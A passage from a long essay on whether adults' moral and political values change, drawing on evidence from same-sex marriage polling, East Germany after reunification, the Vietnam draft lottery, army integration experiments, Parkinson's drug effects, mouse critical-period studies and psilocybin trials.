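People might change their opinion about marriage law because their values change or only because their beliefs about gay people do. Moral judgements of same-sex relations changed along with support for same-sex marriage. In 2006, only 13% of people who thought same-sex relations always wrong supported same-sex marriage, compared with 84% of those who thought them not wrong at all, and the "always wrong" group then shrank. But a moral judgement can itself rest on a belief. Rosenfeld notes that while most gay people hid their sexuality, politicians and religious leaders could portray them as dangerous, and few listeners knew anyone who might contradict them. People who learned that this portrayal was false could drop their opposition without changing their values.

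Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues propose that arguments about harm and fairness persuade almost everyone, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty and purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion should therefore gain support if the harm and fairness arguments favour it, and gain it faster the more they do. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes their study of 74 issues. The case for same-sex marriage appeals to fairness and the case against it to authority and purity, so support should rise quickly. Assisted dying and a ban on pornography have strong arguments on both sides, so opinion on them should change more slowly.

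Arguments could raise support substantially without changing anyone's values, in the sense of their moral concerns. If a fairness argument convinced 6% of opponents each year and an argument from authority turned back 2% of supporters, support would rise from 12% to 48% after ten years and 63% after twenty. It would eventually level off at 75%, where equal numbers of people would switch each way.

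Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested the persuasion step by giving 375 people moral arguments about nine issues. People were more likely to change their opinion if the argument was of a kind they considered morally relevant. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, have since applied the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies, adding arguments about liberty to those about harm and fairness.

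The theory does not easily explain when attitudes changed, however. The fairness argument for gay rights was as good in 1975 as in 1995, yet hostility grew within every generation until about 1991. Something had to bring the argument to people's attention or make them willing to apply it to gay people. The recent decline in support is also hard for the theory to explain, because the arguments haven't changed since 2023.

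For some people, the change does seem to have been closer to a change in values. In Lee and Mutz's panel, those who stopped calling themselves born-again Christians became more than twice as likely to support same-sex marriage. The predicted probability of support rose from 19% to 53% for a person who went from attending church more than once a week to never attending. Someone who no longer cares what her church teaches about sex has changed more than a factual belief. But few people changed that much, and a few may have left their churches because they already disagreed with church teaching about gay people.

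### Friends, presidents and television

Contact with gay people is the cause with the best evidence. In *Newsweek* surveys that Rosenfeld analysed, 22.6% of Americans said in 1985 that they had a gay friend or acquaintance, and 67.0% said so in 2008. He estimates that having one raises a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage, for example from 35% to 53%. The direction of cause is uncertain in such data because gay people are more likely to come out to those they expect to react kindly. Lee and Mutz have firmer evidence because they compared the same people's views over time. Those who gained a gay friend or relative became about 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. The effect remained when Lee and Mutz allowed for the possibility that changed views had led to the friendship.

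Even so, contact explains little of the rise during their study. The share of the panel with a gay friend or relative rose only from 64.0% to 71.3%. If support among that additional 7.3% of people rose by 20 points, average support would rise by about 1.5 points. Contact, declining religion and more education together accounted for roughly 4 points of the 13-point rise. The rest came from influences that reached everybody at about the same time, which their method can't identify. Contact could still matter more if it works slowly. Rosenfeld found that the proportion of Americans with a gay friend passed half around 1995, about 17 years before support for same-sex marriage did.

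Rosenfeld's other possible explanation is Bill Clinton, who promised in his 1992 presidential campaign to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces and named them in his nomination speech as part of the national community. The share of Americans calling same-sex relations always wrong fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Few opinions change that fast, and the timing fits Clinton's campaign. But hostility kept falling after he signed the 1996 law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, so people weren't simply copying him. Lee and Mutz looked for the influence of later leaders and found none. Democrats and African Americans didn't change their views more than others in response to Barack Obama, and neither did Catholics in response to Pope Francis. People in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage didn't change more either.

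Television's effect is the hardest to judge. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention the comedian Ellen DeGeneres, who came out in 1997, and the growing number of gay characters in popular programmes, but their method can't isolate the effect of any one cause. Lee and Mutz didn't measure what people watched, so television may account for some of the 9 points they left unexplained. Money is easier to rule out as a cause, because in the early 1990s the main national groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the income of those supporting gay rights.

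Party may matter more now than it did while support was growing. Between 2008 and 2016, Republicans moved towards support faster than Democrats, and Gallup's figures suggest that Republicans account for most of the fall since 2023. Some of that could be sorting, if supporters of same-sex marriage have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Some could also be sampling error, since Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) gives a margin of 4 points either way for the latest poll of 1,001 people. If the six-point fall is real, cohort replacement is unlikely to explain it. Replacement had been adding about half a point a year on the related question about same-sex relations, so some adults have probably changed their minds back. Someone who kept a running tally would be slow to do that after twenty years of growing acceptance. A higher learning rate or a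 habit of following one's party would fit the change better.

The youngest adults may be moving the same way. In an article discussed by Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel argue that anti-gay bias rose by around 10% in four years, most sharply among the youngest. Cox and his co-authors reply that polls show a somewhat different pattern, with a wide gap between young men and young women.

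Contact with gay people also works differently from most contact between groups. People usually know a friend's race from the first meeting, and someone who dislikes another group can avoid its members. But a man who avoided gay people in 1985 might learn in 1995 that his brother was gay, or a colleague he had admired for years. His earlier choices of friends and neighbourhood couldn't prevent this. Over about two decades, such discoveries changed the social surroundings of adults in nearly every kind of family, including those who normally keep their values by keeping the same company. No similar process has affected opinion on abortion. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman should be able to have an abortion if she couldn't afford more children, and in 2016 the figure was 43.9%.

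## Adults whose surroundings were changed for them

People don't choose whether a brother is gay, and a government or an army can change much more of a person's life without their consent. Such changes should alter adults' values if those values last only because adults choose suitable friends and jobs, but not if adults have stopped learning.

### East Germans after reunification

In October 1990 East Germany joined the Federal Republic and adopted its economic and political system. Since 1945 East Germans had lived under a regime that ran most of the economy and kept incomes close together. In 1988 a graduate there took home only 15% more than a blue-collar worker, compared with 70% more in West Germany.

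Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, studied whether decades of communism had left East Germans wanting more from the state. They used the German household panel, which had added an East German sample in 1990. In 1997 and 2002, its interviewers asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and they counted the two answers closest to "only the state" as support for state provision. They compared people who had lived in the East before reunification with people who had lived in the West, controlling for age, income, education, family and job.

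In the June 2006 version of their paper, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln report that East Germans in 1997 were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour state provision, depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

Part of the narrowing came from cohort replacement, because younger East Germans held views closer to those in the West. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln included only people who answered in both years, the narrowing was about a third smaller on average. They attribute the other two-thirds to individuals changing their minds. East Germans who stayed in the East were 45 on average, so many of those who changed were well past their impressionable years.

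The gap was also widest among the oldest people. East Germans born after 1975 were only 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans to favour the state, compared with 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. East Germans born before 1925 were at least 24 when the East German state began in 1949, and had spent their youth in the same Germany as their western contemporaries. If adults' views had set by 25, they should have differed little from those contemporaries. The test is imperfect because the oldest group also includes people born in the late 1920s, who were young under Soviet occupation. The 49-point gap concerns security in old age, and East German pensioners probably had less private wealth to fall back on. But a gap that grows with years spent under the regime fits a running tally of experience better than values that set in youth.

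### The convergence that stalled

The panel repeated the questions in 2017, and Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that the gap was narrowing much more slowly. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, it would take another 98 years to close on help for the sick and another 208 on help for people needing care. It had kept narrowing significantly only on help for the unemployed, where most of the recent narrowing came from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

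They also followed 2,327 people who had answered in 1997, 2002 and 2017. Averaged over the five questions, the estimated East–West gap within this group fell by 27% in the first five years and did not fall further in the next fifteen. The table compares this with two of the learning rules. The constant learning rate is about 0.06 a year, chosen to match the first five years. The running tally is for someone aged 45 in 1997 who began to notice politics at 14, and so by then had 24 years of experience in East Germany and seven in united Germany. Both rules assume that life after 1990 rewarded East Germans for western views.

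| | Share of the 1997 gap closed by 2002 | Share closed by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, as observed | 27% | 27% |
| Constant learning rate | 27% | 72% |
| Running tally | 14% | 39% |

The estimates are imprecise, and the running tally's prediction is probably within their margin of error. The constant learning rate's prediction is much further off. On these figures alone, it is more likely that people's learning had slowed, or had stopped by about 2002, than that they learned at the same rate throughout.

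However, East Germans were still changing their answers. Adjusted for age, the answers of both halves of the group moved towards state provision on all five questions between 2002 and 2017, by almost the same amount on average. By Bartels's argument about Democrats and Republicans, two groups that learned equally fast from the same rewards should have drawn closer together. The gap barely changed, so the two groups were probably getting different rewards.

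That is plausible, because reunification changed East Germans' institutions much more than it changed the people around them. Most still lived among other East Germans, who would have kept rewarding their shared views with approval. The East's economy was also weaker, with average income around 2000 at about 80% of the western level and unemployment roughly double. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that transfers to poorer states explain about a quarter of the gap in views. When Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar allowed for each state's unemployment rate, the 1997 gap shrank by between a quarter and a third.

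East Germans who moved west did get new neighbours. They made up 7% of the East Germans in the earlier study, and their views differed from those of West Germans at most half as much as the views of East Germans who had stayed. They may have learned quickly from their new neighbours, but they had also chosen to move and were eleven years younger on average. Their views didn't change significantly between 1997 and 2002, so either they had finished adapting by 1997 or they had wanted less from the state before they left.

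### Was the division a fair experiment?

The comparison assumes that East and West Germans would have held similar views if the country had stayed whole. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, dispute this. They found that the regions on either side of the later border already differed in many social and economic ways before the war, that the occupying forces treated the two sides differently, and that a fifth of the population fled from East to West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who fled were the people who most disliked a powerful state, those who remained would have favoured it even if communism had not changed their views.

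Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar reply that the gap grows with the time people spent under the regime, and that individuals moved closer to western views afterwards. The second point is stronger. Selective flight could make the gap larger among older people, because people born in 1920 had many chances to leave as adults before 1961 and people born in 1965 had none. But selective flight can't explain why the same individuals changed between 1997 and 2002. It therefore makes the effect of communism hard to measure, but is less of a problem for the evidence that adults were still learning afterwards.

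It is less certain what they were learning. East Germans were 11 points more likely to say that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, which is a belief about how the world works. But when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for this belief, the gap in views of the state was only slightly smaller. People can also want the state to provide without caring more about others. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln describe experiments by Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann in which East Germans showed less solidarity than West Germans in an anonymous game with real choices between strangers. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar cite later laboratory work with students that found no convergence in solidarity, cooperation or fairness. Helmut Rainer and Thomas Siedler found that East Germans distrusted other people as much ten years after reunification as just after the Wall fell.

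Parents seem to have passed on some of the difference. Among about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, those with a parent from East Germany tended to favour the state more in 2017, with a statistically significant difference on two of the five questions. Being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference once Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar controlled for where the parents came from. These people were all under 28, so their parents' influence may still fade, as Byrnes would expect, but the lasting family influence on Australian twins' social attitudes suggests it may not.

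### A lottery for the Vietnam War

In December 1969 the American government drew birth dates to set the order for drafting young men into the Vietnam War. Men with low numbers were likely to be drafted, while those with high numbers were safe. The draw happened to fall between two interviews of the class of 1965, the high-school seniors whom Jennings's team followed to the age of fifty. Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, could compare men who had held similar views as teenagers and then received different numbers at about 22.

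By 1973 the men with low numbers were more liberal and more opposed to the war, and they were more likely to have voted for the Democrat George McGovern over Richard Nixon. They were also more likely to have dropped the party they had supported as teenagers, and Republicans with low numbers switched more than Democrats did. The effects appeared only among the roughly 260 men who had been heading for college in 1965. College students could put off the draft until they graduated, which for this class meant 1969, so the lottery reached them just as their deferments ended. According to an early version of the paper, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, a man's draft number typically affected his views more than the party he had identified with before adulthood.

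That version also reports that the effect didn't come from serving in the army or from staying longer in education, so new company alone doesn't explain the change in views. The men with low numbers faced a threat that the men with high numbers didn't, and had good reason to think harder about the war. On Byrnes's account, a thought can be pleasant or unpleasant, so a man who pictured himself in Vietnam every day might have had hundreds of bad experiences of Nixon's policy without leaving home. Or he may have learned more about the war and concluded that it wasn't worth fighting. Either way, self-interest had a larger effect here than Sears found for taxes or schools.

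Men who had drawn low lottery numbers still judged the Vietnam War more harshly in the interviews of 1982 and 1997, but their more general liberalism and opposition to military force weakened. By the 1990s only "trace effects" remained, according to the abstract that Blattman (2011) reproduces in *The effects of the Vietnam draft lottery on political attitudes*. In 2018, other political scientists looked for long-term effects of the draft on political attitudes and behaviour and concluded that there were apparently none.

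The update rule can account for this unevenness without any change in the learning rate. People have new experiences every year that bear on their general political views, and these gradually overwrite the effects of older ones. Nobody had a new experience of the Vietnam War after it ended, so a person's judgement of it could stay the same even if they were still learning quickly. Strong memories might also have kept that judgement stable.

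The lottery provides no evidence about older adults, because they had no numbers. The 1969 draw also wasn't properly random, as Berinsky and Chatfield (2015) point out in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers*, and men born late in the year were more likely to get low numbers. This matters only if men born late in the year tend to have different politics for other reasons, and Berinsky and Chatfield argue that the numbers can be treated as random anyway.

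### Soldiers in mixed company

Military service changed whom men spent time with as well as their prospects. Green and Hyman-Metzger, in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites’ Racial Attitudes*, matched draft numbers to white men who took part in the General Social Survey between 1978 and 2021. Men the lottery had selected were less negative about Black people and about policies to help them. The effect appeared only in the age groups from which the army drafted men. Later age groups also received numbers, but the draft ended before the army called them. Green and Hyman-Metzger take this as a sign that serving alongside Black soldiers changed the men's attitudes.

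In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) tested a shorter period of the same kind of contact in Norway. They randomly placed women in some army squads and not in others during boot camp, and the men in mixed squads lived and worked with women for eight weeks. Norwegians usually do their military service at about nineteen. The table gives the effects from the 2018 version of the study.

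| Attitude among men | Effect of a mixed squad |
|---|---|
| Mixed teams perform as well as single-sex teams or better | +14 points |
| Men and women should share housework equally | +8 points |
| Does not completely disavow feminine traits | +14 points |

Six months later, these men's attitudes again matched those of men from all-male squads. They were also no more likely to choose studies, occupations or workplaces with more women in them. Dahl and colleagues conclude that such effects probably won't last without continued intensive exposure.

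The men were in the middle of their impressionable years, but the change still didn't last. The reversal fits continued learning well. If nine-tenths of the effect had gone after 26 weeks, it was fading by about 8.5% a week. At the same learning rate, eight weeks in a mixed squad would have moved the men about halfway towards the views the squad rewarded. That weekly rate is higher than the yearly rates the long panels seemed to suggest. Attitudes may therefore follow surroundings quickly but look stable for decades because the surroundings soon return to normal.

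The men may instead have given the answers they thought their squadmates would approve of, and stopped when they left. Their view of how well mixed teams perform may also have been a belief about one particular team. The study was fairly small, with about 500 recruits, and a researcher quoted in ScienceNordic's *Researchers conducted a gender equality experiment on 500 recruits* thinks people have inflated and over-generalised such findings. Since everyone was young, the experiment also can't show whether forty-year-olds would have responded as quickly.

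It isn't clear why contact in the American army still affected attitudes years later when contact in the Norwegian army didn't. American draftees usually served two years, so they had about thirteen times as much exposure as the Norwegians. If attitudes are running tallies of experience, the longer contact would have a more lasting effect. Some of the Americans may also have come home with friends they would not otherwise have made, who kept rewarding the new attitudes.

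### Exposure at eighteen and later

Few experiments include people of very different ages, so most of the evidence on age comes from matching survey answers to local or national conditions at different points in people's lives. For immigration, researchers linked the German household panel to the share of migrants in each county. They tracked 5,127 people who turned 18 between 1995 and 2018 and asked them repeatedly whether they worried about migration to Germany. They compared people who had grown up in the same county in different years.

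People were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to express worry later for each additional percentage point of migrants in their county when they were 18. The share of migrants in their county when they were 30 had only a small effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If views were a running tally of experience, the two years should count equally in the views of a 40-year-old, so the result favours the impressionable-years hypothesis.

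The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Respondents were 27 on average and none was older than 45, so relatively few could have reported on their life at 30. For most of them, the lasting effect of conditions at 18 means an effect that lasted about a decade. Comparing two ages also can't show whether openness drops sharply at 25 or falls gradually between them.

The effect was also the opposite of the one on white draftees. The researchers avoided the word "contact" because living in a county with more migrants is different from sharing a barracks with them. The effect was smaller in rural counties, which they suggest may be because people there meet more often.

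Gavresi and Litina (2021) studied economic shocks in *Past Exposure to Macroeconomic Shocks and Populist Attitudes in Europe*, using surveys from 34 countries between 2002 and 2016. They counted people as exposed if national income per head fell by at least 3.4% in a year when they were 18 to 25. People with more exposure voted slightly more for populist parties later in life, by 0.026 standard deviations for each standard deviation of exposure, and trusted politicians and parliaments less. The voting effect is weak and significant only at the 10% level. (One sentence in the introduction calls this effect a decrease, but the abstract and the results describe an increase.)

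Current hardship mattered too. Gavresi and Litina measured it by recent unemployment, difficulty living on one's income and low-skilled work in manufacturing. People who had lived through a recession when young reacted less to it than people who hadn't. Gavresi and Litina attribute this to experience-based learning, in which someone who has already seen bad times gives less weight to new ones.

That pattern would appear even if the learning rate never fell. Suppose two people both learn at a rate of 0.1 and both have an experience worth −1. The first expects nothing bad, so her value starts at 0 and falls by 0.1. The second has already been through a recession and starts at −0.5, so the new hardship surprises her less and her value falls by only 0.05. The past and current shocks also aren't comparable, since one is a national recession and the other is a person's own circumstances, and the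 survey had new respondents in each round. The study therefore can't show how much more a shock changes values at 20 than at 45.

### Immigration attitudes in bad times

Recessions and the arrival of refugees also changed many older adults' circumstances, or at least the news they heard. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020), in *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes*, followed people through such events in nine panels from Europe and the United States. The Dutch panel ran from 2008 to 2017, while unemployment rose from under 3% to over 7% and fell again. The British panel covered the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, when newspaper coverage of immigration tripled.

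In the Dutch panel, 58% of answers in 2009 were the same as in 2008, and 50% of answers in 2017 still matched those of 2008. If every year had brought as much lasting change as the first seemed to, fewer than 1% would have matched by 2017. Most of the year-to-year differences must have come from careless answers or passing influences, while people's underlying positions stayed stable.

Kustov and colleagues reduced the effect of careless answers by averaging several questions. The averages correlated at 0.72 between 2008 and 2017 in the Dutch panel, and at 0.81 between 2014 and 2017 in the British one. They estimated the reliability of the Dutch answers at about 0.8, which puts true stability over those nine years at about 0.90. At the same rate of change, it would be 0.87 over twelve years, compared with about 0.80 for basic values in the Netherlands.

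Kustov and colleagues put more emphasis on structural equation models in which the attitude at one interview predicts the attitude at the next with a coefficient close to 1. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the active updating model also assumes a coefficient of 1. How much people changed depends on the size of the new influences, so the correlations are the better guide. They also report that people's views quickly returned to their usual level after a shock, which does point to a fixed baseline.

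Average attitudes were also fairly stable. Kustov and colleagues think that shocks make immigration matter more to voters without changing their opinion of it. This may explain why attitudes look less stable in the German panel, where 35% to 40% of people changed their answer from one interview to the next and concern peaked in 2016, after more than a million refugees arrived. The German question asks how worried people are, and someone may worry more when the subject is in the news every day without becoming less willing to admit refugees.

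Younger people's views were less stable. In the Dutch panel the correlation over nine years was 0.54 among people under 30 and 0.75 among older people, and in the British panel the figures were 0.72 and 0.81. Kustov and colleagues count this in favour of the impressionable-years hypothesis. It fits a gradually falling learning rate equally well, because comparing only two age groups can't show whether stability keeps rising after 30. People in their twenties also move house and change jobs more often, which could also explain some of the difference.

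The older group's views may have stayed steady because adults had nearly stopped learning about immigration, or because the crises did little to change what rewarded those views. A refugee crisis fills the news, but a man who opposes immigration may still have the same friends, who still agree with him. Even moving house may do little to change this. Kustov and colleagues cite research by Rahsaan Maxwell, who found that moving to a cosmopolitan city had little effect on Germans' attitudes to immigration. City residents are more favourable to immigration largely because people who already favour it move there.

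Kustov and colleagues accept that wars and changes of regime might change attitudes that persisted through a recession and a refugee crisis. East Germans went through such a change, and it closed about a quarter of the gap among people the panel followed for twenty years.

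## Adults whose reward signals were altered by drugs

Reunification, the draft and mixed barracks changed what adults experienced, but researchers had only their survey answers, often years apart, and had to guess what learning happened in between. Drugs that act on the brain's reward signals let researchers study that learning more closely.

In the update rule, r − v is the difference between how good an experience was and how good the person expected it to be, which neuroscientists call the prediction error. According to the leading theory, this error is carried by dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. Dopamine cells fire faster when an animal gets an unexpected reward, hardly respond to a reward it fully expected, and briefly stop firing when an expected reward doesn't come. This change in firing then adjusts how attractive the animal finds whatever led up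 to it.

Parkinson's disease destroys many of the cells that make dopamine, and people with it have increasing trouble moving. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that these drugs also act on the reward pathways.

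### Gambling and shopping on Parkinson's drugs

Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these impulse control disorders, and estimates of how common they are differ widely. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports them in 12.7% of 613 Parkinson's patients and 1.6% of 179 people without the disease. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, gives about 45%, including binge eating (23.2%), compulsive shopping (15.1%) and gambling (4.2%). The survey uses a broader list, which also includes obsessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication.

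In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (2020), Binck, Pauly and colleagues found signs of impulse control disorders in 15.4% of 253 Luxembourg patients taking agonists and 6.9% of 217 who weren't.

*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) reports on 411 patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The estimate was 51.5% for those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4% for those who never had, although the second figure is imprecise (4.8% to 30.0%). Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with higher risk, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. Levodopa showed no strong association, though *Advances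 in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* links high doses of it to the disorders too.

Nobody assigned these patients to agonists at random, and the Spanish patients with impulse control disorders had fallen ill younger and more often had an impulsive personality beforehand. Doctors are also likely to stop the drug when the behaviour is at its worst, so some patients might have improved anyway. But the effect of dose and the recovery after stopping make it very likely that the drugs are a cause. We know less about how often patients recover. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on remission.

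### How a drug could make gambling attractive

One explanation is that an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors when dopamine would normally dip, so losses have less effect on learning. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* explains that models often fit people's choices better with one learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected and another for outcomes that are worse. The first rate is often larger even in people who take no drugs.

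Suppose a woman wins 30% of her bets, and a win is worth 1 to her and a loss −1. Her average bet is worth −0.4. If her learning rate is 0.1 for both wins and losses, the value she attaches to gambling will settle around that average. If a drug cuts her learning rate for losses to 0.02, the value will settle around +0.36 instead, and she will be drawn to gambling even though she still loses 70% of her bets. If she then stops the drug and keeps betting, the value will on average fall below 0 after about seven bets.

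Alternatively, the drug may make the thought of gambling exciting, with no learning involved. Byrnes draws a similar distinction between finding a thought appealing and expecting a reward. If the drug works this way, the behaviour should begin soon after the first dose and end when the drug leaves the body. Corvol and colleagues found that longer treatment brings more risk, whatever the dose, which fits learning better. The gradual recovery also fits learning better, but doctors often reduce agonists in steps because of withdrawal symptoms, so the recovery may only reflect the falling dose.

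On either explanation, what these patients wanted depended on their current reward signals. Because they were 62 on average, this is hard to reconcile with a learning rate that falls to 0 at 25, at least for gambling, shopping, food and sex. These cases aren't evidence that ordinary life changes adults as much, because a drug that stimulates the receptors all day is a much stronger influence than a new colleague or a pay rise.

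These studies also did not measure political or moral values. A patient who loses his savings at roulette may think gambling is just as foolish as before, and be ashamed of it. Some patients also had a history of impulse control disorders before they fell ill, so in their case the drug may have strengthened an old craving rather than created a new one.

### Does reward learning slow with age?

If a window for reward learning closed after youth, learning rates in laboratory tasks should fall during the twenties, but the clearest fall comes earlier. In *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, 12- to 14-year-olds had higher learning rates than adults, while 15-year-olds did not differ from adults. A window that closed at 15 would close before the impressionable years are usually thought to begin. Even this pattern is tentative, because the study included only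 25 adolescents.

*Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* (Xia, Master and colleagues, 2021) tested 187 people aged 8 to 17 and 110 aged 18 to 30 on a task in which the right choice was rewarded only some of the time. Performance improved with age, but that doesn't settle how learning rates change. When a task's rules stay the same, a lower learning rate can help because it stops people from overreacting to one unlucky result.

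These tasks may not measure a stable property of the person. In theory, people should learn faster when rewards keep changing, but in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, participants in both age groups used higher learning rates when the environment was stable. A learning rate that shifts in the wrong direction between versions of a task is an unreliable basis for estimating how fast the same person's values change.

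Evidence on later life is thinner. *Developmental Changes in Learning* (Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger, 2017) describes learning from outcomes as changing across the whole lifespan. The dopamine system weakens with age, and older people tend to do worse than young adults at learning from unreliable rewards, though part of that difference may come from memory or attention. The Parkinson's patients show that a weakened dopamine system can still drive strong new wants when stimulated.

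### A window for social reward in mice

The best evidence for a critical period comes from mice and concerns only social reward. In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019) housed each mouse with other mice for 24 hours on one kind of bedding and alone for 24 hours on another. They then checked whether the mouse spent more time on the bedding it had shared than it had before the two housing periods.

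Researchers tested male mice at 14 ages between 21 and 112 days. The learned preference was strongest at 42 days, when mice reach sexual maturity, then declined and had disappeared by 98 days. Females followed largely the same pattern. The researchers date early adulthood in mice to 60 days and mature adulthood to 90, so the preference seems to have declined gradually through young adulthood rather than dropped suddenly at the end of adolescence.

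Learning about cocaine, unlike learning about social rewards, didn't decline with age. Mice aged 42 and 98 days developed equally strong preferences for a place where they had received the drug. Nardou and colleagues trace the difference to oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding that weakens certain connections between cells in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. This weakening was much smaller in brain tissue from 90-day-old mice than from 40-day-old ones.

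One dose of MDMA (ecstasy) restored the social learning. Of the mice tested at 98 days old, the 11 that had received MDMA two days earlier learned to prefer the social bedding, and the 13 that had received salt water did not. The effect lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. Cocaine did not restore the learning, and neither did MDMA if the mouse was alone after receiving it.

In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (2023), Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues reported the same effect for four more drugs, in groups of 9 to 18 mice. The longer a drug's effects last in people, the longer the critical period stayed open in mice.

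| Drug | Length of a human experience | How long mice could learn again |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Two days, but not a week |
| Psilocybin | 3 to 6 hours | Two weeks |
| MDMA | 3 to 6 hours | Two weeks |
| LSD | 8 to 10 hours | Three weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36 to 72 hours | At least four weeks |

None of these drugs changed how well adult mice learned about cocaine.

The reopening has not replicated well so far. Lu, White and colleagues ran the same experiments in five laboratories for *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior*. According to the full preprint, in three of them, young mice learned to prefer the social setting and adults didn't, which supports the claim that the window closes. The other two couldn't get robust learning even in young mice. The three successful laboratories then gave adult mice psilocybin, and the adults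 still didn't learn in any of them.

The attempt to reproduce Nardou's result used nearly seven times the dose and one-hour social sessions instead of full-day ones. The mice also lived alone for three days between the drug and the training, which could matter if the drug works only in company. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem* quotes Jennifer Mitchell, a neuroscientist who doubts that simple mouse tests reveal much about what psychedelics do. Her doubt applies to both the original finding and the failure to reproduce it. For now, the closing of the critical period is reasonably well supported, but its reopening, at least by psilocybin, is not.

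If people have a similar window, a person's learning rate depends on the kind of reward. A sixty-year-old could learn to crave a slot machine yet learn little from the approval of new friends. In that case the Parkinson's evidence wouldn't carry over to values, because approval is the reward that supposedly changed the Bennington students and the Norwegian recruits, and that keeps settled adults as they are. But East Germans were still changing their answers at 45, and Americans of sixty became less hostile to gay people. If a human window does close, it apparently doesn't close completely, unless all these people changed only their beliefs and not their values.

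### Psychedelics and human personality

Early trials suggested that psychedelics could change adult personality. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (2018), Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues gave two doses of psilocybin to 20 patients with depression that other treatments hadn't relieved. Three months later the patients were less neurotic and more extraverted. But the study had no comparison group, and people who recover from depression would be expected to worry less and go out more.

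Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, compared psilocybin with a standard antidepressant in a six-week randomised trial of depressed patients. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports that neuroticism fell by 0.63 with psilocybin and 0.38 with escitalopram on the trial's measure. Openness to experience, the trait people most often associate with psychedelics, rose by 0.23 with psilocybin and 0.28 with escitalopram. Since an ordinary antidepressant produced the same kind of changes, much of the effect is probably recovery from depression.

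Results on openness in healthy people conflict. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* cites a pooled analysis of two placebo-controlled trials that found higher openness 14 months after a high dose of psilocybin, and a later placebo-controlled trial that found no significant change after one month.

Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) examined values directly in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, using a trial that randomly assigned 89 healthy adults to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. None of the Big Five traits changed more with psilocybin than with the placebo after one week or 12 weeks.

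Self-reported values changed after psilocybin. Participants rated how much things such as concern for others had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). After 12 weeks, the average rating for concern for others was 0.53 in the low-dose group, 0.66 in the high-dose group and 0.15 in the placebo group. Both psilocybin groups also reported more self-acceptance and a stronger search for meaning.

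These are people's own ratings of how they changed. Participants could almost certainly tell whether they had taken psilocybin, and 37% had taken it before, so many would have had expectations about its effects. The same trial measured empathy and social responsibility with standard questionnaires before and after the session and found no difference between the groups. Either the questionnaires were not sensitive enough to detect a real change, or people believed they had become more caring when they had not. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues call the findings tentative.

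None of these trials varied whom participants spent time with in the weeks after the drug. If the mouse result does carry over to humans, a change in values should come from those companions, because an open window has no effect on its own. Participants would change towards whatever their friends rewarded in those weeks, which for most would be what their friends had rewarded before the drug.

### From laboratory rewards to caring

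In a typical learning task, a participant finds out which of two pictures pays more often. She wants the money as much at the end as at the start, so she has learned a better way to get it. Learning to care about a friend or a cause is different, because the friend or cause comes to matter for its own sake.

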